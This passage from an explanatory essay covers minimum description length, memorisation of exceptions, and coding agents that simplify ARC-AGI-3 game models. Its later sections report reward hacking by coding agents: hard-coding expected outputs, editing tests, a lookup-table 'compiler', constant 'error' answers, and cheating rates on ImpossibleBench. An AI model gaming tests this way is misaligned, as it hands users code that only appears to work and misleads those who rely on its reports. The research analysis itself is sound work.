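The limit under MDL also depends on the length of the rule. In Alice's code for yes-or-no labels, a 60-bit rule shortens the description of 100 cases if it has up to six exceptions, and of 1,000 cases if it has up to about 350. The Tolerance Principle is more lenient than MDL for the smaller set and stricter for the larger one. (A 20-bit rule could have 22 exceptions in 100 cases, which matches Yang's limit by coincidence.)

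Luck and Mehta compared the principle with a simple measure of storage. They divided a language's verbs into groups that conjugate alike and counted one unit of memory for each exception and C units for each rule. Giving a group its own rule saves memory if the group has more than C members. Suppose 100 verbs fall into groups of 80, 10, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and a rule takes 5 units. One rule for the largest group leaves 20 exceptions, which takes 25 units in total, and a second rule for the group of ten reduces the total to 20. Luck and Mehta found that the best set of rules leaves far fewer exceptions than N/ln N when N is large. However, N/ln N is Yang's limit on the exceptions to a single rule, while Luck and Mehta counted the exceptions that remain after adding every smaller rule that saves memory.

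The best evidence for Yang's threshold comes from infants. Rushen Shi and Emeryse Emond (2023) played 16 sentences to 14-month-olds, who learned a word-order rule when five sentences broke it but not when six did. Yang's formula predicts a limit of 5.77 exceptions for 16 sentences. The infants did about equally well with five exceptions and with none, so the effect looked like a threshold. Evidence from adults is less favourable. Jarosz and colleagues (2025) found that repetitions of the same word also affected learning, but under Yang's Tolerance Principle only the number of different words matters.

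Friedman and colleagues looked for the threshold in BabyBERTa, a small language model designed for child-sized amounts of text. They trained many copies from scratch on a similar word-order rule with different shares of exceptions. The model needed thousands of sentences, and its accuracy fell gradually as exceptions increased, with no significant jump at N/ln N. Repetition helped about as much as new examples, since 4,000 sentences seen ten times gave similar results to 10,000 seen four times. The main test compared the rule with a word order that never occurred in training, so a model could pass even with many exceptions in its data. But accuracy also fell gradually in a second experiment that tested the majority pattern against the exceptions.

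### Groups that appear only once

"Went" is worth storing because it recurs in the data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that an accurate learner must also memorise cases it has seen only once. He treats each class of data as a mixture of subpopulations, such as photographs of different bird species in different settings. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so even a large sample contains only one example of many of the rare ones.

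Suppose 100 uncommon species each account for one in 1,000 bird photographs, and 10,000 oddities each account for one in 100,000. In a sample of 1,000 photographs, about 37 of the uncommon species and 99 of the oddities appear exactly once. Suppose also that the learner cannot guess their labels from the other photographs, but one labelled example is enough to recognise the rest of its group. Memorising the 37 species then corrects 3.7% of future predictions, while memorising the 99 oddities corrects only 0.1%. The learner cannot tell from a single photograph which kind of group it belongs to, so if it avoids storing the 99 nearly useless labels by memorising none of the 136, it loses 3.8 percentage points of accuracy.

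Feldman's theorem makes this exact. On average, the error rate exceeds the best achievable one by at least

τ₁ × (number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong),

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once in the sample. For 50,000 samples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the samples appear only once. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guessed their labels would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15%.

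A two-part code doesn't get shorter when such labels are put in the model, because each label occurs only once and takes at least as many bits there as in the list of corrections. But Bob classifies new photographs without the corrections, and in this case he would need them.

The theorem also covers wrong labels. A learner should memorise the label of an example it has seen only once if that label is more likely to be right than any other. If many similar examples have a different label, the odd label is probably wrong, and memorising it can do harm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that memorisation may reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical data sets.

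Some of the evidence comes from differentially private training, which prevents a network from memorising individual labels by limiting how much any single example can affect it. In results Feldman cites, this reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Private training also adds noise, which could account for part of the loss.

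Feldman then tested the theory more directly with Chiyuan Zhang, who had earlier trained networks on random labels. They counted a label as memorised if networks usually got it right when the example was in the training set and usually got it wrong when it was not. In standard image collections, some memorised examples were mislabelled or strange, and others were correctly labelled but unusual. Removing the memorised examples from the training set clearly reduced accuracy on new images. They also found pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the first made networks much worse at classifying the second. Reviewing this work, *SoK* (2023) points out that the useful and useless examples look alike until someone measures their effect on test cases.

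### Memorisation after the rule

Memorised exceptions can therefore help a network that has already learned the general pattern. Memorising can also continue after it has stopped being useful. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) studied this in small transformers trained on an artificial language without exceptions. Each sentence had a core of five words, one from each of five categories in a fixed order, and a sixth word at the beginning or end. Each category had ten words, so there were 100,000 possible cores. The training set contained half of them, each in all 20 combinations with the sixth word.

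Encoding a sentence takes 35.4 bits for a network that has learned nothing and 20.9 for one that has learned the grammar perfectly. Early in training, the code lengths for training sentences and new sentences fell together towards 20.9 bits. Generalisation and compression therefore happened together, whereas Morris and colleagues had suggested that language models start to generalise only once they have filled their capacity for memorising. The smallest network stayed near 20.9 bits, but the largest went on to encode training sentences in fewer bits than the grammar justifies, while its code for new sentences became much longer. By the end, the largest network gave almost every training sentence a higher probability than almost every new one.

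Wang and colleagues used no weight decay or other regularisation, but a penalty on description length would not necessarily have prevented this. A list of which cores occur in the training set takes about 100,000 bits and saves one bit on each of the million training sentences, a net saving of about 900,000 bits. The absence of the other cores is a real regularity in the training data, although it reflects only how the researchers divided the sentences. If each core had occurred once instead of 20 times, the list would have saved only 50,000 bits, less than its own length, and the grammar alone would have been the shorter description.

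### Removing what a network has memorised

Deleting memorised information is another way to find out what it is good for. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) divided a network's weight matrices into components and measured each one's curvature, which is how sharply the average loss rises when the component changes. Curvature is high for components that many inputs use, and close to zero for those that matter only for a particular passage, because changing them makes no difference to the other inputs. They deleted the components with the lowest curvature in a few layers.

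They first tried this on an image network trained with random labels on 10% of its photographs. Afterwards, the network reproduced 3.5% of the random labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the true label for 66.5% of those photographs, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

The results were more mixed for OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. Before the deletion, it completed almost all of a set of memorised passages word for word, and afterwards it completed 3.4% of them. The table shows how much of its original performance it kept on other tasks.

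| Kind of task | Performance kept |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |

The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the model had memorised sums or used a precise mechanism that few other tasks need. Low curvature shows that the model uses a component for few inputs, whether that component stores a wrong label, a rare fact or perhaps a procedure for carrying digits.

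A bits-back penalty on description length would probably erase much the same information, because it adds the most noise to the weights where noise raises the average loss least. In that case it would remove rare facts along with wrong labels.

### Telling signal from noise

An exception is signal if its label is right and the same case, or others like it, will come up often enough to affect future predictions, and noise otherwise. Description length measured on the training data can detect exceptions that repeat in those data, such as "went" or the century years in the calendar, but a repeated exception can still be wrong. Memorising a misspelling that a thousand web pages have copied from one another saves as many bits as memorising a genuine irregular verb.

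The training data alone cannot show whether an exception that occurs once and resembles nothing else is true or a recording error. Suppose a thousand labels contain four isolated exceptions. If the clerk who recorded the labels makes one mistake per thousand, about three of the exceptions are probably true, but if the clerk makes three, probably only one is. The labels and their description length under any fixed code are the same in both cases. A second clerk's independent record would help, because two clerks with these error rates would both get the same yes-or-no label wrong at most about once in 100,000 cases.

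## Coding agents that simplify their models of ARC-AGI-3 games

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the coloured-grid puzzles, consists of deterministic games, in which the same inputs always produce the same result. Recording that result a second time adds nothing, and a rule that predicts a move wrongly must be incomplete, because the mismatch can't be a recording error. An agent can play these games by writing a program that predicts what each move will do. To keep the program from turning into a list of the moves seen so far, researchers have tried repeatedly asking the agent to simplify it.

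### The games

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each turn, the player presses one of a few keys, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move, and nothing changes between turns. The player gets no instructions, and so has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

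The score, called relative human action efficiency, depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes on each level compared with first-time human players. Exploratory moves count as actions, but reasoning and running code do not, so an agent with an accurate program that models the game can test thousands of plans in it without lowering its score.

The foundation also used program length to check that the games differed from one another. It considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. This test is lenient because only near-copies, or games with solutions that are longer than necessary, would fail it. If both separate solutions are as short as possible, a joint program must be at least as long as the longer one, which is at least half the combined length.

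### From special cases to a shared rule

An invented game shows how special cases get into such a program. A blue square sits on a black grid with grey walls and a few orange cells. The agent presses "right" in three different rows. In row 5 the square moves from column 4 to column 11, in row 20 from column 30 to column 52, and in row 33 from column 8 to column 15. The quickest way to make the program agree with these moves is to write them down:

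```
if row == 5 and col == 4: col = 11
if row == 20 and col == 30: col = 52
if row == 33 and col == 8: col = 15
```

This is a lookup table. It reproduces all three moves and predicts nothing about any other position. In rows 5 and 20, however, there is a wall just beyond the place where the square stopped, so one rule covers both moves: the square slides until the next cell is a wall. In row 33 it stopped early, on an orange cell. The agent can keep the third line as an exception or extend the rule:

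```
while next_cell(row, col) != WALL:
    col = col + 1
    if cell(row, col) == ORANGE: break
```

The clause about orange cells has 34 characters and the hard-coded line has 35, so after one such stop program length gives little reason to prefer either. A second stop on an orange cell would need another hard-coded line, while the clause would stay as it is. The clause also carries over to the next level, where the walls and orange cells are in different places.

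The clause rests on only one observation and could still be wrong, since something else in row 33 might have stopped the square. The agent can test the clause by steering the square towards another orange cell. Unlike most of the learners in earlier sections, it can collect more data, but every test uses an action.

### Rodionov's first system

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, calls a program of this kind an executable world model. His first system, from May 2026, used Codex, an OpenAI agent that reads, edits and runs files. A simple controller script passed observations to the agent and sent it the same fixed prompts in every game. The agent worked in a loop:

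1. Play some moves and record the resulting frames.
2. Revise the program until it reproduces the recorded frames.
3. When the controller asks, refactor the program, replacing special cases with simpler shared rules that still reproduce the record.
4. Search for a plan inside the program and carry it out in the real game, stopping as soon as a frame differs from the prediction.

Rodionov calls the third step a "practical proxy" for an MDL-like preference. MADIL, by contrast, calculated the length of every candidate description of a grid.

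With GPT-5.5, the agent completely solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12 out of 100 on average. With GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and averaged 41.29. The results were erratic, and on one game the agent scored 100 with GPT-5.4 but 57.80 with GPT-5.5. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits early to a wrong model of the game and keeps refining it instead of considering alternatives. Simplifying the code would not fix this, because the code for a wrong model can be simplified too.

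The system combined a program, a check against the record and prompts to simplify, so its scores could not show what the simplification contributed.

### An ablation with four variants

To separate these parts, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, built a leaner agent in four variants:

- The textual variant keeps a written description of the game. It can still run Python, but doesn't have to maintain a program.
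- The executable variant must also maintain a program that models the game and plans moves, organised however it likes.
- The simplification variant is the executable variant with repeated prompts to simplify.
- The verification variant adds a fixed program structure and tools that replay the recorded moves.

Each variant played each game once with GPT-5.4 and once with GPT-5.5 at each of two reasoning effort levels, "high" and "xhigh". The 400 games ran between 25 June and 15 July 2026. When a computer restart interrupted one set of 25 games, Rodionov discarded the whole set and started again. Replacing only the interrupted games would have raised the scores, because agents that struggle play for longer and are interrupted more often.

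The controller sends the simplification prompts whenever the agent hands back control, normally after it completes a level or loses. Early in the game, the controller sends one short prompt. Later it sends four in a row, three about the model and one about the planning code. They tell the agent to assume that the real mechanics are simpler than its current explanation. They also tell it to drop distinctions that the evidence does not require, turn case-by-case behaviour into shared rules with parameters, and be able to explain the game in a few short sentences. The agent is told to test each simpler hypothesis against the recorded moves.

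The agent judges for itself what is simple and whether a special case is worth keeping, without using a numerical measure. Under MDL, an exception stays if removing it would add more bits than it saves. The prompts also ask the agent to move facts about a single level out of the rules and into separate data. This need not shorten the description, because the program still has to store those facts. But it separates the rule from the exceptions, as Alice's message did, so the rule can run on the next level without them.

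### The replay check

In the verification variant, a supplied tool tests the agent's program against every recorded attempt from level 1 onwards. It rebuilds the starting position in the program and feeds in the recorded actions. After each action, the program must predict whether the level continues, is complete or is lost. Unless the attempt has ended, the program must also draw the resulting frame with all 4,096 cells correct. A second tool checks that the planning code can solve each completed level within the agent's model of the game.

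This amounts to requiring that L(D|H) be zero, which a lookup table can achieve. The three hard-coded lines in the invented game would pass, and so would a program that stored the recorded frames and played them back. Rodionov therefore forbids the agent to load recorded observations into its model and tells it to hard-code as little as possible. The controller does not inspect the code, so it does not enforce these instructions. The agent is also responsible for running the checks.

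If the agent cannot explain some visual detail, it may patch individual frames in a separate function, the only place where exceptions are allowed. The tool then prints a warning. The prompt describes each patch as evidence that the model still lacks a mechanic, an object or a hidden variable. The patches resemble a list of corrections kept outside the rule, except that they trigger a warning instead of adding bits to the description length.

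These games have no noise like the mistyped labels that made an exact fit dangerous. Rodionov notes, however, that the check may lead the agent to spend effort on decoration that has nothing to do with winning. Passing the check also does not show that the model is correct in situations the agent has not yet met. Similarly, the rule that every fourth year is a leap year works from 1901 to 2099 but fails in 2100.

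### What the simplification prompts added

The table gives average scores over the 25 games. The last two columns compare the simplification variant with the executable one.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification | Change in score | Tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 | −2.94 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 | +8.38 | 1.7 times |
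| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 | +7.19 | 2.6 times |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 | +3.39 | 2.2 times |

Agents given the simplification prompts scored higher in three settings and lower in the weakest one. Rodionov had expected that repeated refactoring might harm an agent that has not yet formed a stable model, and he interprets the lower score this way. The scores for individual games partly fit this explanation. With GPT-5.4 at high effort, the simplification variant did better on 15 games and worse on 9, but a few of those 9 scores were far lower, including one that fell from 95 to 0 and another from 90 to 5.

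Swings of that size also occurred in other settings, in both directions. With GPT-5.4 at xhigh effort, simplification was accompanied by a drop in score from 96 to 11 on one game and a rise from 17 to 100 on another. Later levels count for more, which adds to the variation. In a six-level game, an agent that gets stuck on level 2 for any reason scores at most 4.76, while one that completes four levels scores at most 47.62.

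With one run per game, it is hard to tell an effect of the prompts from luck. The scores for individual games give standard errors of about 7.5, 7.5, 5.6 and 4.9 points for the four changes, in the order of the table. None of the changes is as large as 1.5 times its standard error. Averaged over all four settings, the gain is 4.0 points, with a standard error of about 3.2. This is mild evidence that the prompts help, but it is also consistent with no effect.

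With GPT-5.5, the executable variant scored lower than the textual one at both effort levels. The simplification prompts only raised the score back to about that of the textual variant.

The prompts also made the agent do more work. The token counts in the table are weighted by price, so a token the model reads counts for less than one it writes. The simplification variant used 1.7 to 2.6 times as many weighted tokens as the executable one. Four extra turns after each level give the agent four more chances to look at old frames and notice a mistake, whatever the prompts are about. A fair control would send the same number of review prompts without mentioning simplicity, but the study didn't include one. Higher reasoning effort was a better use of tokens. The GPT-5.5 executable variant at xhigh effort scored 69.70 with 74 million weighted tokens, while the simplification variant at high effort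 scored 58.35 with 138 million.

The executable variant's main prompt already asked the agent to keep the implementation as simple as it could without losing useful planning. The comparison therefore measures the effect of repeating and elaborating that request.

A larger gap is that Rodionov did not measure the length of any program. It is unknown whether the prompts made the programs shorter, how many special cases disappeared, or whether the agents with the shortest programs played best. Without this information, the study's evidence about a kind of prompt bears only indirectly on description length. Rodionov has published the files from all the runs, so someone could count the special cases left at the end of each game and compare them with the scores.

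The verification variant scored highest in every setting, beating the simplification variant by 0.62 to 8.56 points. It received the fixed structure, the templates and the replay tools together, so the gain cannot be credited to the replay check alone. The study also had no variant with verification but without simplification. A replay check might make simplification safer, since it exposes a rule that the agent has simplified too far, but the study cannot show whether it did. The check did not prevent every failure. On one game, the verification variant with GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort scored 4.76 while the simplification variant scored 100, which Rodionov attributes to tunnel vision in that run.

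### A stronger model with written notes

Changing the model mattered more than changing the variant. The average over the four variants rose from 34 with GPT-5.4 at high effort to 73 with GPT-5.5 at xhigh. Rodionov then ran updated versions of the textual and verification variants with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Variant | Effort | Score | Levels unsolved | Actions | Weighted tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
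| Textual | xhigh | 92.34 | 5 | – | 32 million |
| Verification | xhigh | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 91 million |
| Textual | max | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 31 million |
| Verification | max | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103 million |

At the highest effort, the textual variant completed all 183 levels with 41% fewer actions than the human total of 17,135. It was not required to maintain a program, and it had no scheduled prompts to simplify and no replay tools. It could still write short scripts, and its prompt still included an instruction to describe the game concisely. Rodionov concludes that the three added mechanisms were not necessary for this model on these games. The verification variant still scored higher, and it completed every level at the lower effort too.

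The games were public before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may have been in either model's training data. Rodionov removed the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers from everything the agent could see, and he blocked internet access. In an earlier setup, one agent had apparently downloaded material about the game it was playing. A model might still recognise a game from its frames, and if it remembered the game, it would not need to infer a short rule from the moves. The foundation also describes the public games as an easier demonstration set.

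Scores on non-public games have also risen quickly. Frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

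OpenAI had made the same point about memory in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With these settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a public game. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. Researchers cited in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* point out that rival developers cannot use the adapted harness. ARC Prize cautions that its games are closed and deterministic, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

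ARC Prize also looked at how GPT-6 Astra played and found that it had developed its own terse notation for objects, rules and plans in its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a third harness, where it could run code, it built small libraries of solvers for individual games, and for one game it wrote a script that compared its predictions with what happened. This is close to what Rodionov's prompts had asked for. But ARC Prize did not test whether the compact notes improved play, and a short notation can record special cases as easily as general rules.

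### Programs that predict other agents

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured program length in a related task. Their system, ROTE, predicts another agent's next action from its observed behaviour. A language model writes 30 Python programs that might produce that behaviour. ROTE weights each program by how well it fits the behaviour, then predicts the next action by weighted vote.

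The main test used a small grid world in which agents followed ten hand-written scripts, such as patrolling the walls clockwise. Predicting several steps ahead, ROTE got up to 52% of the scripted agents' actions right, while the best language model that predicted actions directly reached 34%. When people acted out the scripts, the figures were 33% and 18%. ROTE could also reuse programs it had inferred in one grid to predict the same agent in another, where a list of positions and moves from the first grid would have been of little use, and it did this better than the other methods.

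Jha and colleagues found that shorter programs tended to predict more accurately, both in the grid world and in a simulator of household robots. They did not explicitly include program length in the likelihood, and they suggest that their approach naturally favours simple descriptions.

Length did enter the calculation elsewhere, though. The prompt asked for concise code. More importantly, each program starts with a prior weight, which is the product of the probabilities that the language model gave to the program's tokens as it wrote them. Because improbable programs have long codewords, this prior is a penalty on length, measured in a code that the language model supplies. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives each program the weight

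2^−(L(H) + L(D|H)),

which is the two-part code again.

ROTE's likelihood assigns a probability of 1 − ε to the action that a program predicts and divides ε among the others. With six possible actions and an ε of 0.1, for example, encoding the actual action takes 5.6 bits if the program's prediction is wrong and 0.15 if it is right. An extra clause that corrects two wrong predictions therefore raises a program's weight if the language model can encode the clause in fewer than 11 bits. That would be very few tokens unless they were easy to predict. In principle, ROTE is closer to formal MDL than Rodionov's prompts are, although its minimum probability of one in a million for each program may limit the penalty on a long program.

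The evidence that short programs predict better is also indirect. Jha and colleagues compared average length with average accuracy as they varied the number of programs the language model wrote. With more candidates, ROTE has a better chance of finding an accurate program and a short one, so accuracy could rise and length could fall without either causing the other. A more direct test would take programs that fit the same observed moves equally well and check whether the shorter ones predict the following moves more accurately.

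## Coding agents that hard-code the answers to tests

Programmers usually give a coding agent a written specification and tests that pair inputs with expected outputs. The agent can pass a test by implementing the specification or by writing the expected output into the program. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally hard-coded outputs in this way. The model usually tried several general solutions first. After repeated failures, it sometimes changed the tests to match its code or returned the expected values directly, often with a comment marking the line as a special case.

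### Why a pass-or-fail reward makes exceptions free

Under a pass-or-fail reward, a program receives full reward if it passes every test and none otherwise. This is the exact-fit requirement again, with L(D|H) fixed at zero, but L(H) now has no weight. A program with fifty hard-coded answers receives the same reward as a program with none, so the agent has no incentive to replace them with a rule.

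A preference for short programs discourages hard-coding only if there are enough tests. Suppose each hard-coded answer takes 40 units of code and the general algorithm takes 400. A lookup table takes 200 units for 5 tests, half the length of the algorithm, and 2,000 units for 50 tests. The two are equally long at 10 tests, so the preference favours hard-coding below that number and the algorithm above it.

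Agents also write programs that combine an algorithm with hard-coded answers. Suppose a simpler algorithm of 150 units gets four tests in five right, and the agent hard-codes the rest. With 10 tests, this program takes 150 + 80 = 230 units, much less than either the table or the full algorithm. It remains the shortest passing program up to about 30 tests, about three times as many as a comparison of only the table and the full algorithm would suggest.

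The penalty also needs the right weight. If each passed test earns one point and the penalty subtracts c points for each unit of code, a hard-coded answer is worth adding when c is below 1/40. With n tests, the full algorithm is worth writing when c is below n/400. To discourage hard-coding but not the algorithm, c must fall between these limits, which is possible only when n is above 10. For 50 tests, the range is 0.025 to 0.125. If the agent can also write the simpler algorithm, which fails a fifth of the tests, the upper limit drops to 0.04.

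If the penalty on program length is high enough, an empty program scores best. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, describes such a case, in which a model rewarded only for code quality produced empty code or comments.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how well programs that pass visible tests work in other uses. Its 30 systems-programming tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents tested were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which ran models from several other developers.

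The tasks average 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining tables and grouping rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification requires these combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

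All the models scored close to perfectly on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points on tasks with a reference program under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those above 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the 90th-percentile gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), so tasks of similar size could have very different gaps.

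Most of the gap did not come from hard-coded answers. In one database, the code for grouping rows could not find columns that a join had added. Each feature worked by itself, and the program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, without using SpecBench's tests. The compiler had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. The gap therefore measures poor generalisation from any cause, and its growth with code size is weak evidence of how often agents build lookup tables.

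### Whether a length penalty would have caught the lookup table

For the C compiler task, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output. AIDE, the search program that was generating and scoring successive versions of the code, had found a genuine compiler earlier in the same run. It kept the table instead because the table passed more visible tests.

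| Program | Lines | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | 2,900 | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine compiler from the same run | 7,900 | 53% | 43% |
| Claude's supervised compiler | 186,000 | 97.8% | 83.3% |
| Reference compiler | about 50,000 | 100% | 100% |

A length penalty would have increased the table's lead over the genuine compiler from the same run, because the table was 5,000 lines shorter and already scored 44 points higher. Without a penalty, the reference compiler would have beaten the table by three points on the visible tests. But it was 47,000 lines longer, and a penalty of more than three points for those extra lines would have put the table ahead.

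The task had only 46 visible tests, so the table used about 63 lines per test. At that rate, it would be as long as the reference compiler at around 790 tests. A table covering the 299 held-out tests as well would have taken about 22,000 lines, less than half the length of the reference. Lines are a crude unit, and the reference is probably not the shortest compiler that could pass the 46 tests. But a preference for shorter programs would favour a real compiler only if it had fewer than 2,900 lines, and the 7,900-line attempt still failed almost half the tests. The table was shorter because there were so few tests, just as listing the sixteen leap-year labels was shorter than any rule.

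Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, found a similar table while training a language model to work as a team of agents. The table scored 1,247 on a compiler task, compared with 289 for the best honest compiler. The task's designers had expected lookup tables, so they re-tested each compiler on altered copies of the test programs. But the alterations were superficial, and the table still matched all 518. When Zarov and colleagues altered the programs more thoroughly, the table failed on 98.6% of them.

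Other shortcuts are much shorter than a table. Across the 147 training environments, Zarov and colleagues fixed problems with lookup tables in 2, constant answers in 16 and delegation to existing software in 15. One task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that result. In another task, a server supposedly written from scratch in Rust started one written in Python. A length penalty would favour both shortcuts over honest solutions.

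A program that delegates to existing software might even pass held-out tests, because that software follows a general rule. The program is short because the language available to the agent already contains a solution, just as a standard library with a calendar lets a program handle the year 1900 without extra code. Zarov and colleagues therefore check how the agent built its program as well as what the program outputs.

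Constant answers are an old problem in program repair. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an example from GenProg, which used a genetic algorithm to repair faulty programs. GenProg had to repair a list-sorting program, but the only check was whether the output was in order. It produced a program that returned an empty list. This program passes the check and is shorter than any sorting algorithm.

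### How often agents hard-code answers

Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, with most of the tests in a file they could read and edit. On the 145 clearly stated problems, Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers 0.7% of the time, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did so 2.1% of the time, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Claude Code also submitted what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions on 20.7% of these problems. One such program computed the answer properly for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, since 0 was probably right for most of the large tests.

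Hard-coding was far more common on the nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers to four of them, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. In one problem, any pair (A, 1) where A is a positive whole number was a correct answer for the input 1, but the test accepted only (20250126, 1). No rule in the problem statement leads to that number, so hard-coding it was practically the only way to pass.

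Gabor and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. On a set of coding tasks that invite such shortcuts, Anthropic's classifier flagged 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs and 1% of those by its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic did not release the tasks or show how accurate the classifier was. Gabor and colleagues saw a similar decline across Anthropic's reasoning models on their own problems, but they caution that newer models may take shortcuts only on harder problems. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

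### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes hard-coding easier to identify by changing tests so that no correct program can pass them. The "one-off" version changes one expected output, so a test might require f(2) to be 5 when the specification implies 4. The "conflicting" version adds a second test that contradicts the first. Agents are told to follow the specification whenever it disagrees with the tests. Any program that passes must break the specification, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

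GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one-off versions of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real software projects, but on only 2.9% of short contest problems. On the one-off software tasks, OpenAI's models usually cheated by special-casing, which means recognising the test and returning what it required. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder usually edited the tests.

An altered test is like a clerk's error in the leap-year labels. The specification is the right rule, and the altered output is a wrong exception to it. If the program must pass every test, even the shortest passing program needs code that produces the wrong output. A length penalty cannot remove that code unless the agent can fail the altered test and still earn most of the reward.

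Changing the instructions had large effects. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with loose instructions and 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The same prompt only brought OpenAI's o3 down to 33%. On the conflicting software tasks, Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by flagging it for human attention. That option lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The flag lets the agent record an exception outside the program, as Alice's list of corrections does.

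### What is known about selecting short programs

A direct test would train or select coding agents with and without a length penalty and count the hard-coded answers in their programs. We know of no such experiment on current agents. Rodionov prompted agents to simplify their game models, but he compared their scores and did not measure the programs.

The closest evidence comes from a program synthesiser that does not use a language model. In *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018), 79.9% of the programs that fitted all their training examples also generalised perfectly, averaged over 18 benchmarks. The share was 84.3% for the final program of each run, after simplification, and 100% for runs that reached the smallest program size found for the benchmark. The paper notes that Helmuth and colleagues had already seen simplification improve generalisation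 in genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and recombination.

Choosing the shortest result from many runs thus helped much more than simplifying a given program, which had only a small effect. The benchmarks were small, with solutions such as a short loop that merges two lists. If the general program is also the shortest one that fits, selecting by length will find it. The compiler task was different because the table was shorter than any compiler the agents produced.

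Programs in genetic programming tend to grow without getting better, which is called bloat. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) tested a method for limiting bloat in a system where a language model proposes the new programs. With this method, the best programs stayed at about 50 lines and their scores improved faster. This is evidence that limiting length need not hinder the search, but it does not show whether the shorter programs contained fewer special cases.

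*TAROT* (2026) found that models with shorter completions had higher benchmark scores. More capable models also wrote shorter solutions, so capability could explain both the shorter completions and the higher scores. The result therefore does not show that penalising length would improve a given model.

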